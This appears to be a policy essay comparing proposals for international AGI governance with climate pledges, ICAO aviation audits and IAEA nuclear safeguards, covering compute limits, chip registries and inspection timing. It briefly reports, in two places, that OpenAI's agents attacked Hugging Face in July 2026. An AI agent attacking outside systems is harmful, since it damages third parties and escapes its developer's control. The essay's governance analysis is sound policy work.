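| Licensing | Who may approve or refuse a training run or release | Approvals, refusals and conditions in the past year |
| Incident reporting | What counts, the deadline, and which foreign bodies may see reports | Reports received, and days taken to pass them on |
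| Emergency powers | Who can order a halt, on what evidence and for how long | Date and result of the last exercise |
| Safety research | Budget, staff, and which results the state will share | Money spent and results published |

For every entry, the government would state whether the measure is in force, passed but not yet in force, planned, or absent. "None" has to be an acceptable answer, so that a country with no frontier developer could file a short, accurate plan instead of commissioning a long, vague one. The headings are close to the shared terms and incident reports that Costa Rica wanted countries to agree on before the next UN Dialogue in 2027, so the Dialogue would be a natural place to try them out.

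It is harder to require each AGI plan to go further than the last, because AGI plans have no equivalent of a climate plan's headline emissions number, where lower is better. A government may also have good reasons to raise a computation threshold that has begun to cover harmless models. The rule could instead allow a government to weaken an entry only if it publicly explains why, and require each new plan to move at least one measure from "planned" to "in force". Reviewers should check the entries against the country's actual laws, because otherwise governments will pledge what they already have, as Russia and Turkey did in their climate plans.

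### Why five years is too slow

On a five-year cycle, an AGI plan written in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would still have been current in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A plan filed at the end of 2026 would last until the end of 2031. If Glenn's May 2026 estimate is right, AI that can rewrite its own code would by then have existed for between a few months and three and a half years.

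The Paris cycle is also slower in practice than scheduled. The stocktake finished in December 2023, but most governments filed the plans it informed between late 2025 and late 2026. That is a delay of two to three years, even before any government had to change a law.

A yearly cycle for AGI could run as follows:

- In January, governments file their plans, marking what has changed.
- By the end of March, a small secretariat publishes a comparison.
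- In April and May, governments put written questions to one another and answer them.
- In July, they meet for the joint review, perhaps alongside the UN Dialogue.
- By the end of October, they file any changes they agreed to make.

This would take up much of officials' time. Suppose a national office needs eight weeks to draft the plan and get the ministries to approve it, and another four to answer questions and attend the review. A yearly cycle would take 12 weeks out of 52, just under a quarter of the office's time. A six-month cycle would take 12 weeks out of 26, nearly half, leaving an office of three or four people little time to carry out the plan.

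If 100 states took part and four experts each spent two weeks on every plan, a round of reviews would take 800 weeks of work. That would require about 18 full-time staff for a yearly cycle, or 36 for a six-month cycle. Those are small numbers for an international organisation, but recruitment could be difficult because the experts would have to understand frontier models, and the companies that build them pay far better.

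Few parliaments can pass a law in six months, so most entries would come back unchanged. A sensible compromise would be for every government to submit a full plan each year, and for those that host a frontier developer to add a short update every six months. The update would contain only facts, such as new models above the threshold, incidents and test results. After a serious incident, any party could call a special review within 30 days. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a good reason to call one, and states would have met by mid-August instead of the following July.

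### Where the comparison breaks down

Pledges suit a subject that governments understand poorly. Governments don't have to agree on what AGI is before they start, since each can say what it regulates and comparing the pledges will show the differences. A country can join with almost nothing in place and improve later. Because nobody imposes a target, the method fits more easily with the American view that each government should legislate for its own people, although the Trump administration's treatment of Paris suggests that it dislikes even this much international review.

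A single defector can do far more damage with AGI than with emissions. In 2025, under a government that promoted coal, American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, more than any other country's. The increase was about 0.2 per cent of the world total. When a large emitter abandons its pledge, the added damage depends on the size of its economy, and other countries have years to respond.

A made-up example shows how AGI differs. Suppose ten frontier projects each have a 5 per cent chance of seriously losing control of a system in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. If nine of them keep promises to be more careful and cut their own risk to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 13 per cent. But if the tenth takes advantage of their caution to race ahead and raises its own risk to 30 per cent, the overall chance rises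 to 36 per cent. That is only slightly lower than at the start, and a single accident might be impossible to undo.

Defection is also harder to detect with AGI than with emissions. Fuel statistics and satellites give a reasonable idea of a country's emissions, whatever its government reports. A government could leave a secret training run out of its AGI plan, and reviewers who only read plans could not tell.

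The best reply to this objection is that pledges can be combined with binding limits. A framework convention, like the one that the former Assembly presidents' expert panel proposed, could require pledge and review of every member and leave the limits to separate protocols. Only the few states that host frontier developers would need to join a protocol on training the most dangerous systems. The other 180 or so would still supply incident reports and emergency contacts. To protect cautious states, the protocol could take effect only once all the leading states had ratified it, though that would give each of them a veto.

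Such protocols have a mixed record. The Kyoto Protocol to the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change took just over seven years to come into force, and did so without the United States. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took less than two years and was much more successful. It covered fewer producers, substitutes for the banned chemicals were on the way, and members could not trade those chemicals with countries that stayed out.

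An AGI protocol could deny advanced chips to states that refuse to join. This would put serious pressure on countries that import their chips, but not on the United States, whose companies design most of them. To influence the US government, the other members would need something else it wants, such as access to their markets.

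## Auditing national regulators against common standards, as in civil aviation

Countries have used access to their aviation markets as leverage for over thirty years. If a country's aviation authority is weak, its airlines may be barred from starting new routes to the United States, or from flying to Europe at all. This arrangement is stricter than pledge and review, because states don't write their own commitments. An international body sets minimum standards, each state applies them to its own companies, and the body audits the states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same arrangement for AI.

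### From the Chicago Convention to national law

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month and signed it on 7 December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Nineteen annexes contain the detailed standards, on subjects from pilot licences to accident investigation. ICAO's governing council can amend an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless a majority of members object. The convention still works because members can update its standards this way without ratifying a new treaty.

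Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as they practicably can. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard, but it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within 60 days if the standard has just changed. ICAO then tells the other members. A similar duty to report differences would be useful for AI even without audits. If the standard required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a government that allowed 15 days could keep its rule, but its partners would know not to rely on a quick warning.

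Under Article 33, a state must accept another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, which gives states a reason to comply. It may refuse those issued under requirements that fall below those standards.

### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO began its current audit programme in 1999, after accidents increased in the late 1980s and 1990s. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, auditors work through a standard list of questions. The edition used in those years had 790 questions in eight areas: legislation, the aviation authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports.

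Auditors mark each answer satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. A state's "effective implementation" score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of applicable questions. If 700 questions apply to a state and 490 of its answers are satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent. A state that builds no aircraft skips the questions on aircraft design, and an AI audit could treat countries without a frontier developer the same way.

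ICAO also sorts the questions by what it calls the eight critical elements of an oversight system. The right-hand column below lists a possible AI version of each.

| Critical element | World average, end of 2024 | What an AI auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | 78.3% | Does a statute give someone authority over training and release? |
| Detailed regulations | 74.9% | Do the rules match the current international standard? |
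| State system | 72.6% | Does the regulator have enough people and money? |
| Qualified technical staff | 63.2% | Can those people test a frontier model? |
| Guidance and tools | 71.7% | Do they have secure computers and current test procedures? |
| Licensing | 74.0% | Does the regulator check developers before they train or release? |
| Surveillance | 63.1% | Does it keep checking afterwards? |
| Resolving safety issues | 57.1% | When it finds a problem, does someone fix it in time? |

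The overall average rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent at the end of 2024 and 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

An audit of legislation alone would make West and Central Africa look about as safe as ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. States in the two regions average 82.6 and 84.5 per cent on primary legislation, but 35.7 and 70.5 per cent on resolving safety issues.

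*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures in certification. Either certificate holders don't do in practice what the certificate implies, or the whole programme misses its goal. The African figures show the kind of gap that underlies the first failure. The second is harder to rule out. Trager and colleagues note that 76 per cent of countries complied with international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen.

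Scores can also fall. Between 2014 and 2024 ICAO compared 89 repeat audits with the ones before. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39 (44 per cent), by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that the audits work, but with so many declines, a good score is a poor guide to a regulator's performance ten years later. A gap that long is realistic, because ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025, and at that rate reaching every member once would take almost a decade. The new head of the programme sees a "clear need" to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO has not decided on any.

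It is hard to say how much safer the audits have made flying. ICAO takes the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999, applies it to later traffic, and compares the resulting projection with actual fatal accidents. Actual accidents are far below the projection, but accidents per flight had been falling for decades before 1999, so almost any later programme would look good by this comparison. ICAO itself lists better technology among the causes of the improvement.

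### Where the pressure comes from

ICAO does not penalize states for low scores. It issues a more urgent finding, a "significant safety concern", when a state lets an airline or other approved body keep operating without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. States agree in advance that ICAO may publish their audit results and red-flag any such concern they don't address quickly. ICAO cannot ground aircraft itself, but other governments can refuse to let them in.

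The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign regulators in 1992, seven years before ICAO's programme started. Category 1 means that a country's regulator meets ICAO standards. Under Category 2, the country's airlines can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on their flights. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. The EU has published an air safety list since 2006 and can use it to ban a single airline or every airline that a given state oversees.

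The FAA rates national regulators, so a well-run airline suffers for its government's failings. This is harsh, but it gives the airline a strong reason to lobby its government for a better regulator. An AI equivalent would give a careful developer a reason to want its government to inspect careless competitors.

Thailand shows how long the process can take. ICAO audited the country in January 2015. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports that Thailand met only 21 of 100 criteria. ICAO's list of questions is much longer than that, so the figure is best treated as rough. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that spring. ICAO published its red flag in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December.

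Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority, which began recertifying the country's airlines from scratch. The concern was still open in December 2016, when the prime minister and ICAO's secretary general agreed to speed up their work on it, according to Wings Magazine's *ICAO assists Thailand with safety oversight audit finding* (2016). ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

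Nigeria improved faster, with its score rising from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*. The later figure comes from a follow-up mission, which checks whether a state has fixed its earlier failings, so a full audit might have produced a lower score.

### The 2023 proposal for AI

Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization to certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Most of them were academics, and two worked for Microsoft, whose models such a system would cover. The organisation would write standards with national regulators, then check that each state had put them into law and could enforce them. It would probably also check results, as the international anti-money-laundering body does.

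A state could meet the standards by requiring three kinds of licence:

- one for each frontier model that takes more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with information for the regulator before training starts
- one for each company that uses more than a set amount of computation to train models
- one for each data centre with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers

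The first and third figures are consistent, since 1,000 advanced chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly twelve days. But 10²⁴ is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would now cover many ordinary models, though the proposal says regulators would have to adjust the figure.

Member states would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of AI products whose supply chains involve uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a separate agreement based on the chip export rule.

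*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes two versions of enforcement. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Every country would like others to bear the cost of imposing sanctions. The strong version addresses this problem because a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would put its own certificate at risk. The drawback, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, is that the arrangement could collapse if a few big markets left.

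The proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but a military AGI that escaped control could endanger everyone, whereas a badly maintained fighter jet endangers few people abroad. The exclusion is also easy to exploit. The military AGI cluster that the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed, for example, would need no licence.

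The Millennium Project's certified licensing is similar in outline, but it starts from a definition of AGI instead of an amount of computation, has no comparable trade penalty, and gives the job to a UN agency. Trager and colleagues doubt that the UN is suited to the job, because the Security Council's permanent members have diverging interests in AI. They suggest that an independent non-profit organisation could do it without a treaty.

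The 2023 report called for a summit to set milestones and for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of the summit. Three years later, no government has set up such an organisation, and the United States opposes any global regulator. The closest proposal in official debate is Costa Rica's, for mutually recognised tests and audits, and it carries no penalty. There is also little technical groundwork. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, finds that firms rarely adopt formal AI standards, which often take 18 to 36 months to write.

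### What an auditor could check today

Aviation regulators know fairly well what a safe aircraft is. Engineers have agreed on how to test an engine or a wing, and investigators have studied decades of crashes. Regulators can also measure failure clearly by counting accidents. *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*, by Ssenono, reports that airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. AGI has no such record and no agreed safety test, so an auditor can't check that a regulator applies the right one.

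Without a perfect test, an auditor could still check legislation, resources, staff, tools and the handling of known problems, which are among the eight critical elements. Licensing and surveillance do depend on such a test, at least in part. An auditor could now honestly certify that a country has a working AI regulator, but not that AI from that country is safe. For certification generally, Cihon and colleagues similarly advise emphasising governance criteria that will last and adjusting the technical ones as AI changes.

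This approach would suit the variety of existing laws. Schwab and colleagues found that nearly all of the twenty jurisdictions they studied address the same four functions but structure them differently, and that a quarter of the instruments govern a single sector, such as finance. Auditors could compare countries with different legal structures by asking whether someone in each government can stop a dangerous release, regardless of which ministry has that power.

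A single percentage would be a poor summary of an AI audit. ICAO's formula counts every question equally. If an AI audit did the same with 100 questions, five of them about halting a release, a regulator could fail all five and still score 95 per cent. ICAO now calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety. An AI audit should go further and refuse a certificate to any state that fails certain questions, whatever its total score.

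The significant safety concern is the part of aviation auditing that would transfer best to AI. Suppose a regulator's rules prohibit models from giving serious help with biological weapons, and the regulator finds that a model does so but lets the developer release it anyway. Auditors could flag this at once, without first deciding what a perfect test would be, because the regulator would have broken its own minimum requirements.

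Aviation also offers a sensible compromise on secrecy. ICAO publishes countries' safety scores but keeps its security audits confidential, because the gaps they find in areas such as keeping bombs off planes would help attackers. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that other member states see only two charts. An AI body could publish how well a regulator is staffed, but not the security weaknesses of the developers that regulator oversees.

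Audits of AI regulators would need to be updated faster than ICAO's audits are. ICAO published new audit questions at the end of 2024 and planned to use them from July 2025, but it didn't start using the ones on companies' safety management until August 2026. A developer can release several generations of AI models in that time.

### Would trade law allow it?

Trager and colleagues think world trade rules would allow countries to use trade restrictions to enforce common AI standards, assuming the rules apply to AI at all, which is debatable. The rules let a government restrict trade to protect life or health if it doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse for protectionism. A separate exception covers essential security interests. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel would probably apply a necessity test, weighing how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes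 to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available.

The importing country could easily argue that its goal is important. It would have more trouble showing that requiring a certificate contributes to that goal, because a certificate would show only that the exporting country has a decent regulator. Testing the model itself would be an obvious, milder alternative. The government could reasonably answer that tests miss things and that it needs to know how the developer trained the model, but a panel might not accept that answer for every product.

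A ban on all goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified countries would be especially hard to defend. It could cover a car because one engineer had used a chatbot from such a country to design the door handle, and customs officers would have no way to find that out. A ban covering only the models, online access to them and devices that run them would be easier to enforce and justify.

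WTO rules favour national regulations that follow an international standard, but the body that sets the standard must be open to all WTO members. Standards set by a club of like-minded states that excluded China would not have this advantage. The law may matter less than retaliation, because a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

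### Regulators in poorer states

Many states cannot afford an aviation authority with specialists in every field, so groups of countries in East Africa, Central America and the Pacific pool specialists in regional safety bodies. ICAO now offers to assess these bodies too, for a fee. AI specialists cost more than aviation specialists, and the AI organisation could similarly monitor companies for any government that asked. But a state that delegates the work remains responsible for it. ICAO warns that the state still needs enough staff of its own to deal with the regional body and act on its reports.

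Help after a bad audit matters as much as the audit itself. When a 2016 audit found a significant safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the regulator's staff, and the country resolved the concern.

Most poorer states have no frontier developer to regulate, so an audit should mainly check whether they would notice a large data centre being built and could refuse it. A developer avoiding oversight would look for a country that couldn't. ICAO had audited 187 states by January 2025 and says they oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. The remaining few, among them Somalia and Tuvalu, account for little of that traffic, but an AI auditor could not accept similar gaps, since a single data centre in an unaudited country might be enough to train a dangerous model.

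Poorer countries would also face import bans under standards that others had largely written. The ITU finds that many delegations from the global South lack the money and time to take part in standard-setting. Without funding to take part, these countries would have good reason to see certification as a way for rich countries to protect their own AI companies.

### Auditing the strongest developer

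Market pressure works when the state under audit depends more on other states than they depend on it. Thailand needed foreign routes for its tourists. If the AI organisation refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to stop using American models, which many of their companies depend on. The United States could also respond with its own controls on chips. The organisation would therefore be tempted to grant the certificate even if the United States fell short of the standards.

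That temptation would be strong today. No federal office can halt a training run or a release, so the United States would fail some of the most important audit questions. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This would encourage those states to join but also give them a say over their own audits.

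The proposal leaves inspection of the leading companies to their home regulators, partly so that international staff can't leak or steal technical secrets. This makes it more acceptable to Washington and Beijing. But if the home regulator is too close to the developer, international auditors may see only paperwork that looks in order.

The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the EU followed a day later, both before the FAA did. The Air Current reported that a later ICAO audit found no significant safety concerns at the FAA, even as lawmakers criticised the agency's oversight of Boeing. The audit may have been right by its own criteria, but foreign regulators did more to keep passengers off the aircraft because they had the power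 to ground it.

Countries other than the United States should keep some testers of their own, even if they join a certification system. The EU's AI Office could order a model off the European market without waiting for an American decision, much as Europe's aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX. But market bans protect people less well from AI than from aircraft, because an AI system can do harm abroad while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An aircraft endangers foreigners mainly when it flies to their countries, where their own regulators can ground it.

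## Declaring and inspecting computing facilities, as under nuclear safeguards

Under nuclear safeguards, a state accepts a limit, keeps accounts of the material the limit covers, declares those accounts to an international agency and lets the agency's inspectors check them. The inspectors enter the plants, count the material and put their own seals on the containers, whereas aviation auditors examine a country's regulator and leave the aircraft to it. For AI, inspectors would count advanced chips and check what their owners use them for.

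### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, sets different rules for two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised not to give such weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and other members may sell it to them only under safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed having them.

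Each state without nuclear weapons signs its own agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based on a model from the early 1970s. The agreement works in five steps:

- The state sets up a national accounting system, with an office that collects records from every plant.
- It declares its nuclear material and sends the agency the design of each facility.
- Each plant takes stock, usually once a year, and compares the result with its books.
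- Inspectors check the books, weigh and sample the material, and look at their seals and cameras.
- The agency reports what it can conclude, and its board can refer a state that breaks the agreement to the UN Security Council.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg. It should end the year with 510 kg. If it has only 500 kg, inspectors have to find out whether 10 kg is missing or the measurements were wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency judges how serious a loss is by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb. Its goal for how quickly to detect a loss depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

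| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Measurement error is a problem at large plants. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error leaves 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, unaccounted for. This is partly why the agency also relies on seals and cameras. Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers.

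### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, including the Tuwaitha research centre. They checked the material Iraq declared and found nothing wrong with it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors to whom the Security Council had given much wider powers found a secret enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

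The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

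An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake of early nuclear safeguards, which focused on declared sites and could miss secret ones. Its inspectors would also need chip sales records, electricity data and the right to visit undeclared buildings.

### What inspectors could not compel in North Korea and Iran

Inspectors first checked North Korea's accounts in 1992 and soon found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. The agency, which also had intelligence from member states, asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and the agency had no means of making it open them. North Korea eventually left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

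Iran is the current test of nuclear safeguards. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, according to the text of the agency's latest report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency signed a deal on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared it over on 20 November.

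A second war began in February 2026. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that September, but inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Before June 2025, they had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade. At 60 per cent enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to verify this stock for 17 months.

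On 18 November 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, repeated that he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear work was peaceful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Three days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had ruled out visits to damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that none of this proves Iran has diverted anything. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks, and inspectors were due there the following morning, but they still don't know the plant's exact location.

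The Iranian case also gives states a reason to fear inspection. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext. A register of large data centres would also help anyone planning to bomb or hack them, so a state would want to know who could read it before handing it over.

### Belfield's four institutions

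Belfield's plan follows the nuclear system more closely than Trager and colleagues' does, because the international body would eventually send inspectors into data centres as well as check regulators. The plan has four institutions, each of which would grow in phases.

| Institution | Nuclear model | Phases |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation of frontier AI | National nuclear regulators | Risk assessments before training; better security; usage reports and audits; approval before release |
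| International AI Agency | IAEA | Test new models; link the testing institutes; agree safeguards at AI summits; monitor compliance; try out inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | NPT | Register chips; record who holds them and audit at random; build controls into chips; withhold chips from states outside |
| US-led partnership of allies and companies | None | Agree a pilot; run it; scale it up; absorb other projects; make agreements with adversaries |

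At first, a developer would only have to argue in writing that a planned training run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does. Later, the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries to meet the agency's standards. Like nuclear suppliers under the NPT, they would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that didn't. Belfield thinks this would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

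Governments have started on the agency's early phases, since several now have testing institutes that belong to a network. Inspections are much further off. The IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model safeguards agreement. At the same pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have one in about 2040.

Belfield also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies, without China. Such an agency would be easier to negotiate, and access to chips would give the allies a strong incentive to join. But it could not inspect the Chinese data centres that Washington worries about most, or give China any assurance about American ones.

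### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start with those two rivals in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Readers who think the risk is much smaller may find the ban excessive, but the draft is still useful because it specifies what a state would have to do.

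| National duty | Limit or deadline |
|---|---|
| Ban large training runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Report medium-sized runs before they start | Above 10²² FLOP, with all code and data |
| Put chip clusters in declared facilities | Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, within 120 days |
| Keep a register of these clusters | First version within 120 days, then an update every 90 |
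| Announce chip transfers | 14 days ahead |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected site | Within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year |
| Create or empower an agency to enforce research limits | Stay in contact with researchers, punish banned work and receive reports of accidental discoveries |

The ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, so the ban would have covered many models that already existed in 2025. A cluster of sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, which few hobbyists could afford. At a good pace, the cluster could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP unobserved in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold.

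Owners could keep their chips in declared facilities and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would check continuously that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden run. If they could not verify this with the available methods, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Broken chips would stay on record until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise a state could report working chips as broken and hide them.

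Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They rely on whistleblowers and national intelligence to help find the rest.

A serious flaw in the draft is that the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Such an inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, and these two countries would be its first members. The draft bases its procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would still monitor the other country under the draft, but satellites cannot show what a chip is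 computing.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing the agreement. It is not a party to the NPT, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

### How long a forbidden training run would take

An inspection schedule has to be faster than the activity it is meant to catch. Suppose a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in practice. The run would take:

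10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

That computation takes 290 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 100,000, and less than three days on a million. The AI equivalent of a "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards is therefore an amount of computation, and the time available to detect it depends on how many chips share the work.

If inspectors came every 90 days, a developer with 100,000 chips could start a training run after one visit and finish it two months before the next. If inspectors needed five days to confirm a suspicion and the government needed another five to stop the run, visits could be at most 19 days apart, so a fortnightly schedule would be sensible.

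Even fortnightly visits would not be enough by themselves. Inspectors can detect that plutonium is missing long after it was taken, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it was used for a forbidden run the day before. An operator who knows the schedule can also pause the run during the visit. Inspectors would therefore need tamper-proof records of what the chips did between visits.

Inspectors could use the records to account for chip-days, much as nuclear inspectors account for kilograms of nuclear material. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 8 per cent of them, so the site would have to account for more than 92 per cent to rule one out. Under the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty, a forbidden run needs less than 0.1 per cent, so the site would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent. A lower limit may be safer, but it is much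 harder to verify at a big data centre.

More efficient training makes the schedule tighter still. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, developers could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model as follows:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
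| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 days | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 days | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 days | 3,700 |

After one year, the run would take less than the ten days needed to confirm and stop it, so even daily inspections would be too slow. By then the agreement would need constant monitoring and a way to halt the chips quickly. It would also need a lower compute limit, because the run would no longer reach 10²⁶ FLOP. After eight years, about 15 chips could complete the run in a month, a cluster just small enough to escape the draft treaty's rule on clusters.

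The trend may well slow before then. But this is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better training methods as well as training itself. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Such restrictions would also be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, since a few researchers with ordinary computers can start developing a new training method.

### Which tools work today

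*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed ways for one government to check another's claims about AI. It found that most of the technical methods still needed years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology.

Checking what the chips do is harder. One method is to repeat part of a declared job on other computers and see if the results match. The developer would want those computers kept where its secrets could not leak, and the inspectors would want to be sure nobody had tampered with them. So both sides would have to trust the same data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

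They are more hopeful about limits on the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but would be too slow for the data that thousands of chips exchange when they train a model together.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more doubtful about such limits because developers are learning to train models with much less communication. Some start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so the limits may still help for a while.

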